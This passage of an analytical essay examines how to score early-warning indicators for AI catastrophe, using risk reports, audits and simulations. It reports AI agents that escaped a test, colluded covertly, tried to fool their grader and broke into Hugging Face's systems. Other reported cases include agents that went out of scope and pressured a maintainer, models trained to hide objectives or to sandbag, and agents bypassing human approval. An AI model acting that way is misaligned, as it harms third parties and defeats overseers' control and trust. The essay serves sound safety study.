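Mehta is concerned with dangers that build up across the whole industry, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models at once. Mehta proposes a counterpart to the countercyclical capital buffer, in which AI regulators would tighten safety requirements when capabilities surge and relax them in calmer periods. The Capability Surge Index would serve the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap, as a published number that the regulator has to address but does not have to follow.

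The index is mainly the growth rate of a quantity called effective compute-at-risk, added up over the leading companies. For a single model, this is

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

where C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. The index also takes in two faster signals, which are the crossing of danger thresholds declared in advance and the rate of improvement on standard tests. Mehta does not specify how to combine the three, or what value would count as a surge.

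The definition is also flawed because it measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, so one model's score can fall when another improves. Suppose two companies each have a model with a C of 100 and an R of 1, and the second model is half as autonomous as the first. The total is 100 × 1 + 100 × 0.5, or 150. If the first company doubles its model's autonomy, that model still scores 1, but the other falls to 0.25 and the total drops to 125. This part of the index therefore falls during a surge. The credit-to-GDP gap has a milder version of this problem, because its trend rises during a boom. The test results might still reveal the surge if they had enough weight.

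Mehta gives the example of an invented model with a C of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an A of 0.7 and an R of 0.15. Multiplying these gives a compute-at-risk of about 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the boundary of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest treatment. But Mehta would use the upper end of each uncertainty range, to penalise companies that disclose little. With an A of 0.85 and an R of 0.25, the result is 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is over the boundary. For this model, the effect is about the same as halving the boundary, which would catch more of the dangerous models but also flag more harmless ones. How many more is unknown, because the boundary is only illustrative and the paper contains no experiments.

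Mehta lists four ways in which the analogy with banking breaks down:

- Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but AI capability has no equivalent accounts.
- No market continually reprices the risk of an AI company, as investors and lenders do for a bank.
- AI capabilities surge over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last for years.
- Central banks can lend to banks in a panic, but there is no comparable rescue once a misaligned system has spread.

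The difference in speed affects lead time. A growth rate calculated over the past two quarters describes conditions from about one quarter ago. That delay matters little for a credit boom that lasts five years, but a surge in AI capabilities could be over before the regulator responds.

The list leaves out the most important difference for scoring, which is that banking has had crises. Aldasoro and colleagues could set a threshold of 9 for the credit-to-GDP gap because they had 30 crises to test it on. Mehta would probably reply that the index does not have to predict anything. The credit gap cannot distinguish a dangerous boom from harmless growth either, and both figures are meant to make the regulator explain its decision in public. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a number, but regulators know roughly how often the credit gap has been wrong, so they can judge how much weight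 to give it. Mehta acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give false assurance by making the system look more rigorous than it is.

Mehta proposes testing the system with exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model by an insider. These would measure how quickly people assess a report and adopt a fix, which would help estimate the required lead time. The exercises would not measure how long before a disaster the index rises, or how often it gives a false alarm.

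### The missing counts

Because no AI catastrophe has happened, researchers can't measure a hit rate or lead time for any of the three metrics, but they could measure a false-alarm rate. Nearly every month so far has been quiet, so they could fix a threshold and a warning window, apply them to past months and count the alarms.

The proposals do not yet give enough detail to score their metrics by lead time and false-alarm rate. The Capability Surge Index has no threshold. The IST levels have no warning window, and analysts could disagree about when each level began. Key risk indicators come closest, because an annual risk limit suggests a one-year window, but the only full example is fictional. Scoring other metrics, such as incident counts, combined loss-of-control scores and test thresholds with a safety buffer, requires the same details.

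### A "low" rating and the hit rate

Developers also publish overall judgements of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The supporting claims are also in words, such as that the models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for these judgements because they don't include probabilities.

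METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

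This is a doubt about the hit rate. A "low" rating could mean that the risk is low or that the methods failed to detect a high one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods would detect a high risk nine times in ten and never raise a false alarm, a "low" rating cuts that chance to about 0.5 per cent. If they would detect it only one time in five, the chance falls only to about 4 per cent, so the reader learns very little from the rating.

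Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be better at recognising tests than it believes, or may have stronger hidden capabilities, and that either could cause a miss. It adds that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, which would shorten the lead time. METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

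A developer's own search can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It found the fourth only after noticing, while preparing material for METR, that the search had missed some relevant transcripts. The first search therefore had a hit rate of at most 75 per cent.

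Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, for a Claude model to review. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about similar incidents, but all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so the scan might still miss other kinds. Because the scan looked for incidents that had already happened, even a perfect result would provide no lead time.

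In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI systems that automate research. This time METR had access to extensive private data. It again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic had missed the crossing. Even specialists with private data could not be sure whether the models had crossed it. Anthropic had also changed this threshold since its previous report in February, so a record of alarms would have to specify which version it used.

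One difficulty is that models now get nearly full marks on many of the tests, so the scores cannot show how far a model's abilities exceed what the tests measure. Most of the autonomy tests had already reached this point for the February report, and the judgement of the models' capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

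Experience after release can partly make up for weaknesses in the tests. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it had to decide whether to release the model.

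## What can be estimated when the event has never occurred

Suppose researchers have followed an AI risk metric for 60 months, it was past its threshold in 12 of them, and no catastrophe has happened. If the warning window is 36 months, the four-outcome table needs an extra column for months whose window is still open.

| | Event followed | No event followed | Not yet known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
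| **Alarm** | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| **No alarm** | 0 | 21 | 27 | 48 |
| **Total** | 0 | 24 | 36 | 60 |

Because the first column is empty, the hit rate and the lead time are unknown, and more months without the event would not help estimate either. The only rate the researchers know completely is the alarm rate, the share of all months in alarm, which is 12 out of 60, or 20 per cent.

Whether the first column is empty depends on how the event is defined. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions of losing control of an AI system and found no agreement. One American bill includes any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, which could cover the coding assistant that deleted a company's database. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great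 damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The deleted database would be a deviation, so the column for deviations already has entries. The column for extinction will always be empty, because no one would survive to record the event.

### Alarms that are still undecided

Statisticians call an outcome censored when observation stops before anyone can know it. The outcome of an alarm in month 50 is censored in this record, because with a 36-month window the alarm could still prove correct up to month 86. Suppose three of the alarm months fell in the first two years, three in the next two and six in the last. The table shows how many of them the researchers can judge with different windows.

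| Warning window | Alarm months known to be false | Alarm months undecided | False-alarm rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 6 | 6/48, or 12.5% |
| 36 months | 3 | 9 | 3/24, or 12.5% |
| 60 months | 0 | 12 | Unknown |

A long window therefore leaves most of the alarms undecided. The problem is worse for measures of AI capability, which mostly rise. If a test score had passed its threshold in month 49 and stayed above it, every alarm would be undecided even with a 12-month window.

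The score can also change suddenly when undecided alarms are resolved. If a catastrophe came in month 61, the nine undecided alarm months would all count as correct, and the hit rate by month would go from undefined to 9/36, or 25 per cent.

Once events do occur, leaving out undecided alarms can bias the result, because an alarm counts as correct as soon as the event happens but as false only after the whole window has passed. Researchers can avoid this by counting only months whose full window has passed, whether or not an event followed.

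### What a clean record can rule out

A record without events still puts an upper bound on the event's probability. If the chance is *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05. With any higher value, a run that long would happen less than one time in 20. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have yet to see a disastrous complication, for series of more than 30 patients.

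The same calculation gives a lower bound on the hit rate when an indicator has caught every event so far. If the true hit rate is *h*, the chance of catching *n* independent events in a row is hⁿ, and the bound is the value of *h* for which hⁿ = 0.05. The table uses the exact formulas because 3/n is too rough when *n* is small.

| n | Yearly chance, after n years with no event | Hit rate, after n events all caught |
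|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 95% | Above 5% |
| 3 | Below 63% | Above 37% |
| 10 | Below 26% | Above 74% |
| 30 | Below 10% | Above 90% |
| 300 | Below 1% | Above 99% |

It takes 300 years without the event to show that its yearly chance is under 1 per cent. An indicator would have to catch about 30 catastrophes without a miss to show that its hit rate is above 90 per cent.

Other industries set much stricter limits than 1 per cent. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from flight records alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Engineers can instead calculate the risk of a complex machine from the failure rates of its parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto,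 Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a power network, whose generators, transformers and breakers have known or modelled failure rates. The paper points out that nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like this.

### Why AI system-years count for less

Researchers could try to lengthen the record by counting systems as well as years. Suppose that 100 AI systems have been in use for the four years since the release of ChatGPT, which makes 400 system-years without a catastrophe. The upper bound on each system's yearly chance of causing one is then about 0.75 per cent. If the systems are independent and each has that chance, there is a 53 per cent chance that at least one causes a catastrophe within a year. Four calendar years without a catastrophe give exactly the same bound on the overall risk, so counting systems does not lower it.

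Even the bound for each system is too optimistic. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent events and a constant probability. AI systems meet neither condition. Many products run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model would appear in every product that uses it. If the 100 systems ran on ten models, with ten products each, the record would be closer to 40 independent system-years than 400, and the bound for each model would be about 7 per cent.

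The probability also changes over time. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that standard calculations of the time between failures are insufficient for AI, because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and new releases keep changing how the systems make decisions. Four safe years with weaker models are limited evidence about a stronger one. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the rate of catastrophe doubles every year. The coming year then carries more risk than all the earlier years together, so the upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe that year never falls below 95 per cent, however long the clean record. The risk may be rising much more slowly than that, or falling as safeguards improve, but it is impossible to tell which from a record of zeros.

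### Replacing the missing hit rate with a judgement

Someone who has to respond to an alarm can assume a hit rate, as long as they state the assumption openly. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in the next year was 1 per cent before the alarm, and the indicator has an assumed hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. By the odds rule used earlier for the household debt service ratio, the alarm multiplies the odds by 7 and raises the probability to 6.6 per cent.

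If the hit rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, the multiplier runs from 2 to 9 and the result from 2.0 to 8.3 per cent. The next table varies the starting probability too.

| Probability before the alarm | After it, hit rate 0.2 | After it, hit rate 0.7 | After it, hit rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 26.9% | 32.1% |

The starting probability matters more than the hit rate here. Raising the starting probability from 0.1 to 5 per cent increases the result almost fortyfold at a hit rate of 0.7, while raising the hit rate across its whole range increases it about fourfold.

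Uncertainty about the hit rate affects the estimated probability more when there is no alarm, as with Anthropic's "low" rating. If the starting probability is 1 per cent, the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.11 per cent when the hit rate is 0.9, but only to 0.89 per cent when the hit rate is 0.2, an eightfold difference.

### Asking experts for the numbers

An interviewer can ask for the hit rate directly: "Suppose the catastrophe happens in 2030. How likely is it that this metric was past its threshold during the year before?" For the false-alarm rate, the interviewer can ask the same question but suppose that no catastrophe happens in 2030. Researchers can check those answers against past months without a catastrophe.

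*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk directly from an indicator by asking experts how likely a step in a cyberattack would be if the attackers had a model that could solve every task in a test up to a given difficulty. For each of about five difficulty levels, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. They first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers combine the revised figures. This version of the Delphi method, a standard way of collecting expert opinion in rounds, can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single attack scenario.

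Dividing a catastrophe into steps gives experts questions closer to what they know, but small errors multiply. If an attack needs six steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has a 1.6 per cent chance. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, the figure rises to 12 per cent. Experts who all slightly overestimate the same defences could therefore greatly underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

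*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates claims in a safety argument that follow directly from the evidence, such as a model's score being below a certain level, from claims that need a forecast. It recommends the Delphi method for claims that need a forecast, such as the claim that a company's executives would shut down a system in an emergency despite the cost.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI and eight sceptical "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It asked how much particular warning signs would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One sign was that by 2030 AI systems were preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. If this happened, the experts who rated it would multiply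 their estimates by 1.9 on average, and the superforecasters by 13.4.

The second average comes almost entirely from one respondent, who would raise their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 per cent, if the warning sign appeared. The other seven would not change their estimates on average. The first respondent gave the sign only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing, which implies a hit rate of 100 × 0.5 per cent, or 50 per cent. By this respondent's estimates, about half of the futures in which AI causes extinction would include this warning by 2030.

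This multiplication is a useful check, because a hit rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The survey by McCaslin and colleagues applied the check to each person's answers and asked for revisions when they failed. The group's averages still fail it, because the superforecasters gave the sign an average chance of 16 per cent, and 13.4 × 16 per cent is over 200 per cent. Researchers should therefore calculate each person's hit rate before combining the answers, and publish the individual figures when there are only eight people.

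### How accurate the experts are

Nobody can check estimates of an event that has never happened, so evidence of their accuracy comes from other forecasts. In 2022, a tournament collected forecasts on threats to humanity from 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute later reviewed the tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, when 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple assumption that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change assumption.

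Such a test can barely distinguish a good estimate of a small risk from a bad one. If all 38 questions had concerned independent events, each with a true chance of 1 per cent, there would have been a 68 per cent chance that none happened. A forecaster who had said 1 per cent and one who had said 0.01 per cent would then both have looked right.

The forecasters' one clear error was to underestimate progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Both groups may therefore expect dangerous capabilities too late, though this does not show that they underestimate the harm those capabilities would do. Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so it does not show whether the worried or the sceptical forecasters are right.

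Discussion may not settle the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament exchanged arguments for four months without materially changing each other's views. The two groups in the study by McCaslin and colleagues started from average estimates of extinction risk of about 17 and 0.25 per cent. An alarm that multiplied the odds by 7 would raise the first to 59 per cent and the second to 1.7 per cent. It is better to publish both results, because averaging them would hide the disagreement that matters most.

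### The objection of false precision

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as 6.6 per cent looks like a measurement when it comes from guesses. Answers about tiny risks can also depend on how the question is asked. The tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was 2 per cent when they asked for a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when they asked for "1 in X" after giving examples such as the risk of dying from lightning.

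Some philosophers and economists have doubted that unique events can have probabilities at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give the usual reply, that every event is unique in some respect and the probability one assigns depends on which events one groups it with. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* considers the same objection for mass atrocities, which are rare and hard to predict, and cites a four-year experiment in geopolitical forecasting as evidence that experts provide additional useful information when they have to give a number. But forecasters in such experiments can learn from how earlier questions turned out, and nobody has had that chance with an AI catastrophe.

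An official who calls an alarm "concerning" without giving a number has still guessed at the hit rate, but nobody can see what the guess is. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and the damage stays level, its developers have to reconsider it, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise could be defended after almost any result.

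The number should still be no more precise than the evidence allows. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as factors of ten, when there is little or no history. The range from 2.0 to 8.3 per cent fits within one band, from 1 to 10 per cent, which is about as much precision as the assumed hit rates can support.

A rough range is often enough to decide whether to act. With the costs used earlier, where acting costs 1 and prevents half the damage, acting is worthwhile above a probability of 1 per cent if the event costs 200, and above 10 per cent if it costs 20. Throughout the range from 2.0 to 8.3 per cent, an official facing the larger loss should therefore act, and one facing the smaller loss should not. The hit rate affects the decision only if the event costs between about 24 and 100, and then it would be worth paying for a better estimate before acting.

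## Using lesser incidents and simulations in place of the event

When the target event has never happened, researchers can score an indicator on milder events that have happened or on simulated ones. These events provide the hits and misses needed for scoring. Epidemiologists use simulated outbreaks this way, and seasonal influenza could serve the same purpose for indicators of bioterrorism.

An indicator's good score on a stand-in is evidence about the target event only if the indicator moves before both for the same reason. Sales of cold remedies rise early in an influenza season because people treat themselves before they see a doctor. They would probably do the same in the first days of an attack with a germ that causes similar symptoms, so a sales alarm that works for influenza may well work for the attack. An alarm set for every December would also score well on influenza, because it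 would come before most epidemics in the Northern Hemisphere, but it would be useless for detecting an attack.

Suppose an indicator has a hit rate of 80 per cent on stand-in events and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Let *s* be the share of catastrophes that would come about in the same way as the stand-ins. Before the others, the indicator is in alarm no more often than in a quiet period. Its hit rate for catastrophes is then

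hit rate = 0.8 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

The last column of the table starts from a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and applies the odds rule.

| Share of catastrophes that resemble the stand-ins | Hit rate for catastrophes | Chance of catastrophe after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 24% | 2.4% |
| 0% | 10% | 1.0% |

The record of stand-in events is identical in every row, so it cannot reveal *s*. That takes some understanding of how the events arise.

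Frequent stand-ins cause a further problem, because an alarm that correctly predicts a minor incident is still a false alarm for a catastrophe. If a fifth of all periods come shortly before a stand-in event, this indicator sounds an alarm 24 per cent of the time, and almost none of those alarms precede a catastrophe. Even if *s* were 100 per cent, an alarm would raise the chance of catastrophe to only 3.3 per cent.

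### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

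OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into by the required method. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Many were looking for a way to fool the program they believed would mark their work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

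The companies contained the intrusion, so on the scale of Stix and colleagues it was far from "strict" loss of control. It still shares several features with the feared event, because the agents acted without permission, cooperated and experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. But their aim was to pass a test. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Both questions matter a great deal for deciding whether an indicator of this incident would also warn of a catastrophe.

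### What had moved beforehand

The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests 11 July as the start of the event, because the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers that day.

Three assessments published before then could count as warnings. In April, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reported a steep rise in cases of AI systems deceiving or disobeying their users. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. After the event, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew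 Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed it and similar incidents at level 2 of the institute's warning scale.

| Signal | Date in 2026 | Lead time | Visible to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in reported incidents (Shaffer Shane and colleagues) | April | 10 to 14 weeks | Public |
| An agent leaves a note for other agents | 12 May | 60 days | OpenAI |
| Report on rogue deployments (METR) | 19 May | 53 days | Public |
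| An agent gets forbidden internet access | 26 May | 46 days | OpenAI |
| Record cheating rate (METR) | 26 June | 15 days | Public |
| OpenAI opens a security incident | 5 July | 6 days | OpenAI |
| Level 2 warning (Institute for Security and Technology) | 6 August | None, 26 days late | Public |

The cheating rate comes closest to meeting the transfer condition for this incident. In METR's tests the model looked for forbidden ways to get a passing mark, and so did the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But METR measured the rate on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about one in 20 of the attackers. The indicator also had no threshold. "Higher than any model before" is a poor substitute, because if cheating rises with capability, nearly every new model will set a record. METR called the finding "a reassuring sign" because a company able to detect this behaviour would probably detect worse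 behaviour too.

The May report was right about the direction of the risk. It forecast that rogue deployments would become much harder to shut down over the following months, but it gave no probability or date, so nobody can say when its warning would have counted as a false alarm.

The lead time of IST's warning depends on whether it is measured from when the conditions for a level were met or from when IST announced it. A coding assistant's deletion of a company's database in 2025 met the written conditions for at least level 2, months before the attack. But IST did not announce the level until August, so an official waiting for the announcement would have had no warning.

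OpenAI had the most specific signals and did not act on them in time. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the 5 July security incident did not know the board existed or understand what the messages meant. They had the affected service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had made a new board. A table of hits and misses would list the May signal with more than six weeks of lead time, even though it never reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

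OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests, but it estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff must now pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a day's warning would be ample. But OpenAI made the estimate for the late-August version of the system, using an incident whose details it already knew, and gave no false-alarm rate.

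All these signals are easier to spot afterwards. One of the investigators wrote a commentary titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so the published evidence had not led even a specialist to expect the attack. Catching a single event also shows only that an indicator's true hit rate is above about 5 per cent.

### Counting reported incidents

A regular count of lesser incidents would supply many more events. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double June's figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Most did no significant harm. In some of the incidents, agents allegedly pretended to be the people in charge of them or got round a requirement for human approval.

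The Observatory relies on public posts on X. If users post about 2 per cent of the incidents they see, and publicity raises that to 4 per cent, the count doubles without any change in the AI systems. The attack on Hugging Face became public in the second half of July, and publicity about it may have caused part of the July rise. The count also didn't reach the press until the end of August, seven weeks after the attack.

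Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to correct for growth in reporting in their earlier study. They collected 3.4 million posts, used one language model to discard the clearly irrelevant ones, and used another to score the remaining 183,420 for evidence of scheming. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7. Relative to those posts, incidents rose by a factor of about 2.9.

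More posting about the subject therefore explains only part of the increase, but the adjustment does not account for changes in how people use AI. If more people let agents edit files and run programs, incidents will rise faster than talk about AI even if the models behave no worse. To correct for this, the Observatory would need to divide incidents by hours of agent use, which only the companies know.

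It is also unclear whether the July figure was a record. The month to mid-March had 319 incidents, and "more than 300" may be no higher. Either incidents fell by about half between March and June and then rose again, or the counting method changed and the two figures are not comparable. An indicator needs a fixed counting rule before anyone can choose a threshold for it.

Other lists depend just as heavily on who reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Using these counts to measure safety would penalise Anthropic for publishing more.

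Researchers must also decide how serious an incident has to be to count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a nine-point scale, on which 516 of their 698 incidents scored 5, the minimum for inclusion, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The minor incidents give a more precise hit rate because there are more of them, but they are less similar to the event that matters than the serious ones are.

### A test with a known number of runs

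When incidents happen during a formal test, their rate can be calculated because the number of runs is known. In a cyber test by the AI Security Institute, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. The Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a Claude Mythos 5 agent was responsible for 15 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

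Researchers could use such a set of runs to score a monitoring program by checking whether it gave an alarm before each of the 10 agents went out of scope, how many minutes before, and how often it gave one in the other 112 runs. Even with 10 hits out of 10, the true hit rate could be as low as 74 per cent, and with no false alarms in 112 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent. Both limits assume that the runs were independent, which they may not have been, because the Institute noticed unexpected collaboration between agents.

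The Institute allowed internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters, so its rate of 8 per cent does not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. At a hundredth of the Institute's rate, 122 runs would produce 0.1 incidents on average, too few to score an indicator. Removing safeguards makes a test informative but less like ordinary use. Such a test is closer to the internal testing in which the July attack began.

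### Contained simulations

A simulation can produce hundreds of failures without endangering anyone. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one to test a combined score for 13 models. They assume that loss of control requires a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They divide these factors into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, hacking skill and deception, which they measure with 29 tasks. The score multiplies the three factors, so one low factor keeps it low. A model with 0.9 for motive and capability but 0.1 for evasion scores 0.081, while a model with 0.5 on all three scores 0.125.

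They then ran the models through 400 longer test cases, with 20 variations of each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent short of memory can shut down a competing program and pass this off as routine maintenance. A case counts as a failure only if the model completes the harmful task and the monitor, another AI model, does not catch it.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the combined score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. For individual model-scenario pairs it was 0.57, and within each of the four scenario types it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting which scenarios a given model will fail in. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95, and that range assumes the models are independent, although five are from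 Alibaba's Qwen family.

A correlation has no threshold, so it doesn't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. A rough conversion is possible if both the scores and the failure rates follow bell curves. For example, the alarm could go off for the highest fifth of scores, and the highest fifth of failure rates could count as events.

| Correlation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 68% | 8% |
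| 0.57 | 48% | 13% |

These figures would be respectable for a crisis indicator, but they don't include a lead time. Huang and colleagues compare the scores and failures of the same finished models, which shows that the two are correlated but not that one comes before the other. To measure lead time, researchers would have to score successive versions of a model and check whether the score passes a fixed threshold before the failures begin.

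The scenarios also draw on the same aspects as the score. Each one combines a motive, a capability and a form of evasion from the list of 13, and evading a monitor is part of the definition of failure. This is like using share prices to predict a financial stress index that includes them. The overlap did not guarantee a high correlation, because the component tests are separate from the scenarios and mostly much shorter. But it does mean the study cannot show whether the list is complete. If real loss of control depended on something else, such as large numbers of agents pooling their discoveries, a score that omitted it could still predict failure in these scenarios well.

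Some scenarios may also measure obedience. In one published example, the model is instructed to keep a hidden copy of a piece of malicious software. A model that complies fails the test by following its instructions, unlike the agents in July, which had been told to use only the intended method.

### Planted faults

Researchers can also train a hidden flaw into a model and ask auditors to find it. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can count hits and misses exactly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four auditing teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it.

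Three hits out of four is compatible with a true hit rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. The exercise also could not produce a false-alarm rate, because all the teams examined the same flawed model. Measuring that rate would require including some sound models without telling the auditors which.

Automated auditors can repeat the exercise many times. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, set an AI agent to investigate the same model. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many separate investigations raised this to 42 per cent. One such agent's failure to find a hidden objective would therefore be very weak evidence that a model has none.

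In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests. Another team tried to identify the underperforming models but could not do so reliably. Further training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others too. Treating any improvement as proof of deliberate underperformance would therefore have caused false alarms.

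The detection rate on planted faults is neither an upper nor a lower limit for natural ones, because a planted fault may be easier or harder to find. Marks and colleagues created their planted fault partly by training the model on documents that described the grading errors, and auditors with access to the training data could search for those documents. A fault that arose by accident might have no such documents to find. But it could also be easier to detect, since nobody would have trained the model to conceal it.

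### Models that recognise tests

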